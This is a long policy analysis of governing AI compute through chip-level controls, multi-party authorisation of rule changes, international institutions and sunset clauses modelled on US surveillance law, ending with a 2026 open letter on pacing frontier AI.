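New York's first version of its law combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version uses a $500 million revenue threshold to decide which developers have the heavier duties. Companies already keep accounts, so a revenue test requires no new monitoring of computers, and the threshold is high enough to exclude hobbyists. But a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors and had no product to sell yet would avoid the heavier duties, whatever it was training. A training-cost threshold exempts more compute over time, because $100 million buys more as chips improve, even if dangerous models come to need less.

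Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Aguirre proposes tiers based on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers would have to register a system strong in two of these before training it, and get a safety plan approved for a system strong in all three. These tiers target the danger more directly than compute thresholds do, but someone has to examine a model to assign its tier, even if its developer is very small. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine, and testing them in a trusted execution environment could keep their weights secret.

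### Exemptions for small users

An exemption protects privacy best when nobody has to apply for it. Under MIRI's draft, anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval, and owners of clusters below the limit could keep them outside monitored facilities. Aguirre's plan would require slightly more disclosure. It would make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless, but would exempt models that used at most a tenth of the compute allowed by the caps. To claim this exemption, a developer would have to supply credible estimates of the compute used to train the model and the most compute used to run it.

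Both proposals also make exceptions for particular kinds of AI. MIRI's technical body could allow larger training runs for self-driving cars or medical technology, and Aguirre would exempt AI that is weak, narrow or passive. These exceptions would spare useful work from a ban or strict liability, but someone has to establish that the work qualifies. Aguirre would have an agency or an accredited auditor approve the developer's safety case. Under MIRI's draft, an international body would still oversee a hospital's project to train a diagnostic model above the limit.

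## Sharing control among several states

A compute threshold protects small users only as long as nobody lowers it, and whoever can rewrite the rules on a guarantee processor can make them more invasive. If one government holds these powers, every other country has to trust its intentions as well as its engineering. China's dispute with Nvidia over the H20 chip suggests that a rival state will not do so.

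### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a weakened AI chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China under US export limits. At the end of July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025), their concerns included American efforts to track chips. Within a week, a senior US official said the US government was discussing software or physical changes to chips for that purpose. Nvidia's chief security officer replied publicly that its products had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them.

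The Chinese side published no proof of a hidden function, but Nvidia could not settle the matter by denying it. Buyers can't fully inspect a finished chip, and Nvidia has to obey American laws, including any that Congress passes later.

Events in 2026 did little to restore confidence. By November the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said this was because China wanted to build its own chips, so fear of backdoors may be only part of the reason. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia, as Wright (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's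 Remote Access to American AI Chips*. Neither the companies nor the host countries had a vote on these rules. A week later *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who accused US officials of using the personal controversy surrounding Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a pretext for tighter controls.

Nvidia also went from defending monitoring software that customers could choose to run to requiring some foreign cloud providers to run it. Smuggling may well justify the change, but the change shows foreign buyers how little they can rely on a company's promise once its government applies pressure.

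### How multi-party authorisation works

Multi-party authorisation is a rule that a command takes effect only if a set number of independent parties sign it. The flexHEG proposal would use it for updates. Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and Brazil control the rules on every guarantee processor, and any four of them can change a rule:

1. The five parties jointly generate a signing key in five shares, so that nobody ever holds the whole key. Manufacturers build the matching public key into each processor.
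2. One party proposes a change, such as lowering a training limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and sends the others the source code.
3. Each party compiles the code, confirms that it gets the same file as everyone else, and looks for hidden functions.
4. Each party that approves uses its share to produce a partial signature on the file's hash.
5. Any four partial signatures combine into one valid signature. Three are useless.
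6. Each processor checks the signature and the version number before it installs the new rule. It ignores anything else.

In a simple version, any two parties can recover a secret because two points determine a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the first three parties hold 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can work out the line and find the 7, but one party alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Requiring four parties takes a cubic curve, because it takes four points to determine one. Real systems use very large numbers, and the parties can sign without ever reassembling the secret.

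A simpler option is to give each party its own key and have the processor count signatures. This leaves a record of who approved each rule, whereas a combined signature may not show which four parties took part. Citizens would probably want to know whether their government had signed.

### Deadlock against capture

With *n* parties and *k* required signatures, a coalition of *k* can force a change through, and

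parties needed to block a change = *n* − *k* + 1

Raising *k* by one makes it harder for an attacker to take control of the system, but also makes it more likely that a sensible change will fail to get enough signatures. To estimate both effects, suppose each of the five parties has a 10 per cent chance of failing to sign such a change, for example because of a quarrel or an election, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of gaining control of any one party's share.

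| Signatures required | Parties that can block | Chance that a sensible change passes | Chance that an attacker can force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99% | About 1 in 120 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 92% | About 1 in 2,200 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 59% | 1 in 100,000 |

These figures assume that the parties act independently, but governments often do not. If the United States and three close allies held four of the five shares, a four-signature rule would give China no protection. China would presumably insist that no set of four signatures count without its own, and the United States would want the same veto.

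The consequences of deadlock depend on what the parties are signing. If they can't agree on a new rule, the old one stays in force. But if chips need a regularly renewed licence and, to prevent abuse, the licence needs four signatures out of five, any two parties can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. The parties could avoid this by signing licences with a separate key that any two of them could use, so that a shutdown would require four to refuse. But two allies could then keep a forbidden project running.

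A veto also protects only the states that hold one. The United States and China could each block a rule aimed at its own laboratories, but neither would have the same reason to block a rule that stopped Indonesia from training a large model. They might welcome such a rule, since it would remove a competitor. If five governments shared control and agreed with each other, Indonesia would have little more protection than if one government held control alone.

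ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses, has protected the master key of the domain-name system in a similar way since 2010. At least three of seven officers must attend before staff can use the key. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed one of these key-signing ceremonies for several days. This did no harm because the existing signatures were still valid, but short licences would be risky because they could expire during such a delay. The officers come from several countries, but both sites that hold the key are in the United States, so American authorities have a means of access to the equipment that other governments lack.

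### The Clipper chip's two key holders

The US government tried splitting a key between institutions with the Clipper chip, its 1993 encryption device. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, which the government kept in two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, held one, and a division of the Treasury Department held the other. Neither part alone revealed the key. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap would get both parts, combine them and decrypt the call.

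The split offered some protection against a thief or a corrupt official in one department, but much less against the government as a whole, because both departments answered to the same president. Foreign buyers had no key holder of their own. Giving one share each to the US and Chinese governments would give stronger protection, since each would have strong reasons to refuse an improper request from the other.

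Clipper's best-known technical failure involved the access field that each chip sent along with the call, not the split. Investigators needed this field to find the right key. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge it, because the only check on it was 16 bits long. Trying about 65,000 values, which took around 42 minutes on average, produced a fake that other Clipper chips accepted but investigators could not use. A user could therefore defeat the system's purpose without compromising the stored keys.

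Opponents of chip controls are therefore right to cite Clipper as a warning about secret designs and about key holders who answer to the same authority, but it is poor evidence on whether rival states could share a key. Clipper's keys also gave access to private conversations, whereas a key that signs rules doesn't directly expose any data, although four dishonest signatories could approve a rule that made chips send data out.

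### Four kinds of institution

Between votes, someone has to run the checks and settle disputes. In the smallest arrangement, two rivals verify each other. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a US–Chinese agreement under which developers must declare training runs above a set size in advance. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrow, tamper-evident records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement aims to provide warning without imposing a cap, so both countries could keep developing AI.

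This arrangement suits equipment that each side has checked itself, and neither side depends on a third country's honesty. But the two sides can deadlock over any decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that both governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

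Daley also warns that records become more revealing as analysis improves. A few years after the two countries agree to share a seemingly harmless log, someone might use a new AI model to work out from it what a laboratory had been doing. And a country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent gains little from warning its rival.

An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would include many more states. The IAEA's 35-member board reserves some seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. No member has a veto, so the board can find a country in breach over that country's objection. But the IAEA can't switch off a reactor. It reports serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France do have vetoes. The board found North Korea in breach in 1993, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon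 in 2006.

The IAEA's weakness at enforcement is partly an advantage here, because an agency that can only inspect and report is hard to turn into an instrument of control. Its membership rules would transfer less well, because the nuclear treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only the inspections they volunteer for. An AI agency with similar rules would have the least access in the United States and China, where inspections would matter most.

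An independent operator could do the routine work under either arrangement. CSET wants a third party certified by the US government to run location checks, and several governments could certify one together. Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise favour limits on frontier development that independent auditors can check, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. A specialist body would have fewer political motives than a ministry, but the government hosting its offices could still raid them, tap them or pass laws affecting them. The operator is therefore better suited to collecting evidence than to holding a key that can change the rules.

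The last possibility is a club of the states that make AI chips and the machines and memory they depend on: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. They could require new hardware in nearly all advanced chips without asking China. No other group could act as quickly, but a Chinese buyer would have the same objection as in the H20 dispute, to several governments instead of one. Taiwan's membership would make it even harder for China to join later, since China claims Taiwan as its territory.

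A club would have leverage over China that some people want to use. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual deal. The threat might get China to negotiate, but it would also confirm Beijing's belief that chip controls are a weapon and speed up the Chinese chip production that would eventually make the club irrelevant.

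A bilateral secretariat in which the United States and China each hold a veto looks like the strongest arrangement for trust between them, because neither has to take anyone else's word. It also gives other states the least say.

### Could a shared regime become a tyranny?

David Schneider-Joseph, an expert on AI workloads who advised the US government on chip export controls, has made the most direct case against a regime that controls the world's compute. He argues that whoever ran it would have great power, because its controls would have to be severe and compute would be important to almost everything. He fears that political leaders could use this control to stay in power permanently, especially while many democracies are weakening. He thinks the result could involve so much suffering and loss of liberty that it might be worse than human extinction.

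Supporters of controls often reply that governments already control uranium without tyranny. Schneider-Joseph answers that uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power station and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so controls on them reach the users themselves. He spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the excessively dangerous uses and leave the rest private, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. He still considers some export controls and identity checks justified, but argues that the danger from controls grows with their severity, and that people who propose severe ones have to weigh it against the danger from AI.

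Shared control partly addresses this, because a leader who wanted to use the system against the world would need the signatures of rivals, who would be among the first victims. The protection is weaker inside each member country. Suppose the five parties approve a rule that large clusters must have permits, and leave enforcement to national police. A government could refuse permits to the cloud provider of a newspaper that criticizes it, and say that it was carrying out an international agreement. The other four parties might not care, or might be doing the same.

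High signature requirements can even increase the risk of permanence that worries Schneider-Joseph. If a rule needs four of five signatures to pass, it usually needs four to repeal, so two governments that like their new powers could keep the rule in place against the wishes of the other three. The parties could require fewer signatures to loosen a rule than to tighten it, but this would also make a necessary limit easier to undo.

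His point about uranium is strong against low limits on chips and weaker against high ones. A limit of 16 H100s would affect universities and small companies, and it would be just as intrusive however many states signed on. A limit of 100,000 chips would leave nearly all users alone, somewhat as nuclear inspections leave households alone. Checking total compute does not require telling dangerous uses from harmless ones, though the limit would also stop some large projects that were safe. The breadth of the rule therefore probably matters more to his argument than the number of governments that support it.

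### Countries without a seat

Most countries have few AI chips and could neither build a rival supply nor threaten to withhold anything, but some have more influence than their own industries would give them. Daley notes that a real US–Chinese regime would depend on other states that host chips, cloud services or parts of a distributed training run, so Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could bargain over inspections on its territory. A country that only buys AI services has no such leverage, even though a change in the rules could cut off its hospitals' access or raise the prices it pays.

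One remedy is a shared seat, in which ten countries divide the fifth key share so that any seven of them could use it. But under a four-of-five rule, the other four parties could still approve changes without them. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require the ten countries' signature for certain changes, such as removing a use from a protected list. This would give a veto to countries that contribute little compute, so the large powers would probably offer it for only a few changes.

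Guaranteed access is an easier concession. The nuclear treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy in return for accepting inspections, and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues similarly aims to preserve access to current, safe AI applications. But a country without a vote has to rely on the voting members to decide what counts as safe.

Countries outside an American-led club may also seek the backing of another power. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. If these countries come to rely on Chinese chips, the club will have little influence over them. The competition might give them some bargaining power, or China might replace the United States as the foreign power that controls their chips.

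### What the 2026 talks produced

The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026, but none produced a public commitment on verification. After the first, in Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observed that Washington had issued no parallel statement and that worries about access and verification could easily derail the talks.

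The September summit in Washington went further. Both governments announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI". The difference is trivial in itself, but a verified limit would require the two governments to agree on much harder definitions, such as what counts as one training run.

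In Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and President Xi Jinping agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's official account had one line on AI, about coordinating on security risks and keeping the technology under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. Neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Compute monitoring would be little help, since a record of a chip's operations can't show whether an officer approved a strike.

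Researchers have made more progress than the governments. In the week after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They examine how to turn broad goals into claims that can be checked through oversight, technical proofs or the computing infrastructure itself. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on nuclear history to argue for doing the technical work before a political opening appears, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

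Such an exchange has a good precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet teams each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods, and in 1990 the two countries ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. An AI version could start with a training run that contained no secrets. Each country would train an agreed public model on its own cluster, let the other's engineers attach a power meter, and see whether both sides calculated the same amount of compute. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could agree to such a trial without either accepting a limit on AI.

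## Expiry dates and legal limits on use

When several governments have to sign each rule on AI chips, a minority of them can block a repeal. If the rule has an end date, a minority can instead end it by not renewing it. For example, if four of five governments must sign, any two can let the rule lapse by not signing again. National legislatures get the same effect from a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. American surveillance law provides 25 years of evidence on how well such clauses work.

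### What a sunset clause is meant to do

When a US president wants to keep a permanent power, Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to repeal it, because the president can veto the repeal. A temporary power ends if either chamber declines to renew it. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) illustrates the difference with the 2002 law that authorised the Iraq war. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal it, but the Senate did not pass the bill and the authorisation stayed in force. If the law had been due to expire that year, the same 268 members could have ended it by voting against renewal.

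An expiry clause also shifts the burden of argument to the officials who want to keep the power, which gives them a reason to produce evidence. Before Congress renewed one surveillance power in 2024, the government declassified court opinions, internal rules and reviews of how the FBI had searched the data. Lauenroth calls the amount of material unprecedented.

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunset clauses help to entrench the mistakes they were supposed to correct. In this account, lawmakers who worry about a harsh security bill accept it because it is temporary, but the review they were counting on turns out to be superficial. Two important surveillance powers have since lapsed, so renewal is less automatic than it looked in 2013, but both had lasted well over a decade.

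### Section 215 expires

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, let investigators obtain a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage inquiry. The section was originally due to expire at the end of 2005, according to *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021). Congress extended it at least six times, eventually to June 2015.

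The last of those extensions passed in 2011, two years before the press revealed that the National Security Agency had used Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Public debate before a renewal does little good if the public doesn't know how the government uses the power. After the disclosure, the deadline did have an effect. Section 215 lapsed for a day in June 2015, and Congress then revived it with new limits.

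It expired again on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal a few days earlier, but lawmakers could not agree on wider reforms, as the digital-rights group EFF explains. In May the Senate passed an amended version by 80 votes to 16, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020), but the two chambers never passed the same text.

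The law then reverted to its wording of October 2001. Investigators could demand only four kinds of business records, such as those of car-hire firms, and needed specific facts linking the person to a foreign power. But Liu notes that the expired power still applied to investigations that had begun before the deadline and to offences committed before it. A similar exception in a compute law could be very broad, since a regulator might open an inquiry into every large cluster the day before its powers ended. A compute law with this exception would also need a final date for unfinished inquiries.

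### Eighteen years of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The program had about 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages between these targets and Americans, and the FBI can search the results for a particular American without a warrant.

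| Date | What Congress did | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Created Section 702 | Replaced a 180-day law that had expired in February |
| 2012 | Renewed it | No major changes |
| January 2018 | Renewed it | Required rules for searching the data and limited FBI searches |
| December 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 in the annual defence bill | None |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years, hours after it had expired | Tightened the rules on FBI searches but let the government collect more information, from more companies |
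| Spring 2026 | Extended it to 30 April, then to 12 June | None |
| 12 June 2026 | Let it lapse | Collection continued under an existing court order |

Congress has changed Section 702 mainly when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Neither the 2018 nor the 2024 renewal won the two-thirds majority in either chamber that is needed to override a veto. Lauenroth infers that their privacy protections might have failed as separate bills, because the president could have vetoed them. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether he would have.

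In 2024 Congress both restricted and expanded the programme. It banned most FBI searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, and required a supervisor or lawyer to approve searches for information about Americans. But it also added drug trafficking to the purposes of collection, allowed searches to vet foreign travellers, and widened the definition of the companies that must help. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the new definition covers a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations. An expiry date forces lawmakers to reopen a law, which also gives supporters of the power a chance to expand it.

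FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Tighter rules appear to have worked, though Goitein warns that the FBI has not tracked all its searches and that the actual number may be much higher.

Congress held several votes over the 2026 deadline but reached no agreement. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that Republican leaders had failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one President Trump wanted. The House then passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), but that bill did not become law either.

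Agencies could keep collecting data after the lapse because a court had approved the programme for a year in March, and the law let that approval run its full term, until 17 March 2027. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that some lawmakers feared companies would use the lapse to challenge their orders and stop supplying data in the meantime. But the orders remain binding, and the court can still enforce them (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026).

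In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also wanted to act before the new Congress took office (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which also contains the new chip controls. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to do so. EFF and more than 25 other groups objected that attaching it would avoid proper debate. They have a point, because a vote for a huge defence bill is not really a fresh vote on surveillance.

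### How often temporary powers end

Outside national security, temporary laws often do end on time. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found that most of the Israeli parliament's temporary laws had expired. Their share of new laws had also risen, from 3.5 per cent in the first parliament to 15.4 per cent in the nineteenth. But the study covered all kinds of law, and lawmakers risk less blame for ending a minor tax rule than for ending a counterterrorism power shortly before an attack.

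Studies of emergency powers are less encouraging. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD, 2022) concludes that sunset clauses often fail to stop emergency measures from continuing. One reason is that renewals can get little scrutiny, as British debates show. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, only four members of the House of Lords spoke in 2003 on whether to renew the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, and one of them was the minister proposing the renewal. In 2006, only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing another counterterrorism law. Parliamentary procedure often limited such debates to an hour and a half.

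De Vries and Molloy conclude in *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws* that sunset clauses can restore democratic accountability only if lawmakers carry out high-quality, evidence-based reviews. Compute rules would be harder to review than most laws because few legislators could judge the technical evidence without help.

### Hardware that reopens and hardware that stops

A legal expiry date doesn't change what a chip can do, but engineers could build an expiry date into the hardware. A permit could cover a fixed period, as in offline licensing. The key that signs a chip's reports could have a certificate that verifiers stop accepting after a certain date. Or the firmware that enforces a rule could stop applying it after a built-in date.

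Some of these methods require the chip to track the date, but its owner may control the clock. An owner could set the clock forward to end a restriction early, or back to prolong a permit. One remedy is to count hours of operation with a counter that the owner can't alter. A restriction set to end after 17,520 hours, the equivalent of two years of continuous use, would last at least two years because the counter can't run faster than real time. It would last four years on a chip that was switched on half the time.

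The more important choice is what the chip does at the expiry date. Suppose a law limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP until the end of 2028, and lawmakers don't renew it. A chip designed to reopen would drop the limit on 1 January 2029 and work normally. A chip designed to stop would need a permit that nobody still had legal authority to sign, so it would shut down, along with any hospital service that depended on it.

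Hardware that lifts a restriction automatically on its expiry date protects owners, because the restriction ends even if the regulator loses its keys, refuses to act or no longer has a mandate. But it enforces the rule poorly. To extend the restriction, the regulator must get a new message to the chip, and the owner has an incentive to block it. The law could require owners to install the extension, and attestation could show which chips had it. This would work with a company that wanted to obey the law, but not with a secret project.

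Chips that stop working when their permit expires help enforce the rule, because their owners need the next permit and will make sure it arrives. A secret project would run out of permits even if inspectors never found it. But this design also gives the regulator, or anyone who steals its keys, power over everyone else's chips.

Stopping also defeats the purpose of a sunset clause. Lawmakers could not let the power lapse without shutting down the country's AI data centres, so the deadline would pressure them to renew the law, whatever they thought of it.

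Accidental expiry has similar consequences. In May 2019 Mozilla let a certificate for Firefox add-ons expire, and browsers around the world disabled ad blockers and password managers until engineers issued a fix. Heim and colleagues compare a shared "start switch" for risky training runs to the locks that are supposed to keep nuclear weapons unusable without authorisation. That default is sensible for a weapon, and perhaps for a few very large training runs, but not for a chip that does ordinary work most of the time.

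One compromise is to prepare a release permit in advance. This signed message would permanently remove a chip's need for further permits, and its holders would have to publish it if the law lapsed. A thief could use it to unlock every chip, so several independent parties would need to hold shares of it. But if those parties failed to cooperate, the chips would still stop working. A chip could instead fall back to a list of protected uses, which would keep the hospital running but still block large training runs after the law had ended.

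### Limits on use, access and retention

An expiry date doesn't prevent misuse while a power is in force, and ending data collection doesn't delete the data the government already has. A compute law would therefore need other limits too.

A ban on secondary use would stop officials from using records for a new purpose. For example, an agency that collected chip locations to catch smugglers could not pass those locations to trade negotiators. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, argue that on-chip checks should establish only whether a developer is plausibly training a model for its stated purpose. They would let the checks take snapshots of the model's weights or record whether it had passed a compute threshold, but not collect the training data. Weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so snapshots are a strange thing to include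 in a limited list, and fingerprints of the weights would be much safer.

Bernabei and colleagues also warn that an agency might try to use a company's own security feature to supply a national database. They point to the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help it unlock a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute, so the legal question remained open. Hardware that never collects the data is a stronger protection than a ban on using the data, because a legislature can lift a ban. Congress could also lift the Chip Security Act's ban on requiring kill switches.

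A warrant requirement controls access to data that the government or a company already holds. In the Section 702 dispute, reformers want to require a judge's approval for searches for Americans' messages. Officials reply that the FBI usually makes these searches early in an investigation, before it has enough evidence for a warrant. A federal district court ruled in February 2025 that the Constitution generally requires a warrant for these searches, but allowed the evidence in that case because agents had acted in good faith.

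A compute law could let a regulator see a cluster's total usage without a warrant but require one for an individual customer's records. The warrant requirement that reformers want for Section 702 would protect only Americans. If a compute law copied that rule, a Malaysian cloud company using American chips would have no protection, even though export checks mainly concern foreign owners. The law would have to extend the warrant requirement to foreign owners explicitly.

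Deletion deadlines limit how much a thief or a later government can find. The proposed traffic gateway could require an operator to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. If inspectors had to choose their samples within 90 days, the operator could then delete everything else and hold about 310 petabytes at a time. Encrypting each day's records with a separate key would make deletion quick, because destroying the key makes the records unreadable. But nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Inspectors who discovered a secret project a year later could also no longer check the old traffic.

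Independent auditors can check whether officials obey all these limits. The 2024 surveillance law required the Justice Department to review every Section 702 target each year and its inspector general to audit a sample of those decisions. It also required the FBI to audit every search for information about an American within 180 days, but only for two years, or until the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own auditing process. The duty to audit a power should instead last at least as long as the power and continue until officials have deleted the data.

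Public logs would make secret changes to the rules much harder. Each entry could contain the hash of the one before it, so anyone with a copy of the log could detect a deleted or altered entry. A chip could reject any rule until it had been in the log for 30 days, which would give owners time to read the code and object. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route, which officials might abuse. Evaders could also use the log to learn what to expect, though a rule that applies to everyone usually has to be public anyway. Surveillance law is much less open. The court order that has allowed Section 702 collection to continue since June was still secret in early December, while Congress debated whether to restore the power.

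### Losing the power when it is needed

The main drawback of a sunset clause is that oversight may lapse before it is needed. Suppose a power lasts two years at a time and each renewal has an 80 per cent chance of passing. The power must be renewed four times to be in force in its tenth year, and the chance of that is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With a five-year term it must be renewed only once, so the chance is 80 per cent.

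This reduces the system's value as insurance. If there is a one-in-ten chance that strict limits on AI will prove necessary, the benefit of having oversight ready would have to be about 22 times the loss from building it unnecessarily, instead of nine times, to justify building it. That loss would also fall, since officials would have fewer years in which to abuse the power, but the money spent on hardware would still be lost.

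Powers can also lapse for reasons largely unrelated to the danger they address. Section 215 ended during a dispute over other parts of FISA. According to Sledge, Democratic support for Section 702 collapsed in spring 2026 after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. A sunset clause is partly meant to let lawmakers withdraw a power when they stop trusting the people who hold it, though supporters of Section 702 could reasonably complain that foreign threats had not changed.

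Tying renewal to conditions could reduce the risk of an accidental lapse and make the reviews more serious. For example, an independent auditor might have to publish a report six months before the deadline, covering how many checks the regulator had made, what it had found, and whether anyone had used the data for another purpose. If the regulator had kept within its limits, the legislature would have to vote on renewal separately, not as part of a defence bill. If the regulator had exceeded its limits, renewal would require a two-thirds majority. If it had blocked the audit, the power would end.

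These conditions would give the auditor a lot of influence, so the government should not have sole power to choose or dismiss the auditor. The conditions also need to be specific. An auditor can count improper searches, but a condition that "the danger from AI remains serious" would let a government justify almost any renewal.

A transition period would help if the vote still failed. Section 702's nine months of continued collection gave Congress time to reconsider without an immediate gap. A compute law could similarly let inspectors finish checks already under way, while barring new ones and setting a firm final date. Too long a transition would in effect renew the law despite the failed vote.

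## Oversight that can be expanded later: a useful option or a first step towards misuse

Many supporters of compute governance would start with a small system that governments could expand if AI became more dangerous. Opponents see the ability to expand as the main danger, because the people who later decide whether to expand the system may not share the aims of those who first accepted it. Permanent powers may outlast any reason for them, but a sunset clause can end them just before an emergency.

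### The case for building a little now

An option is the right to do something later without any duty to do it. Suppose a complete system for limiting AI training would cost 20 units and bring a benefit of 120 if strict limits proved necessary. The units can stand for money, lives or anything else people value. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the limits will prove necessary, building everything now brings an expected benefit of 12 for a cost of 20, a loss of 8. A government could instead spend 2 on the slowest preparations and pay the 20 only if it needed the full system:

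0.1 × (120 − 20) − 2 = 8

Waiting for evidence turns a loss of 8 into a gain of 8, but the gain disappears if the evidence comes too late or someone uses the preparations for another purpose.

Employees of frontier AI companies made a similar argument in a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warn that automated AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

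The early signatories of the open letter included roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to figures quoted in the blogger thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

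Other signatories already disagreed about the next step. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. His colleague, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and has promised to resist a "bureaucratic hell" of endless approvals. Both could sign the letter because it doesn't specify which tools governments should build, who would control them or what would justify using them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter understated the danger. Other critics saw it as the beginnings of international tyranny.

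### The Institute for Progress criteria

The Institute for Progress later assessed the letter's claims and found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It still recommends preparing, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures such as a ban on data centres.

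IFP would make pacing conditional. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or to useful applications of existing AI. Any policy adopted now should meet five criteria:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
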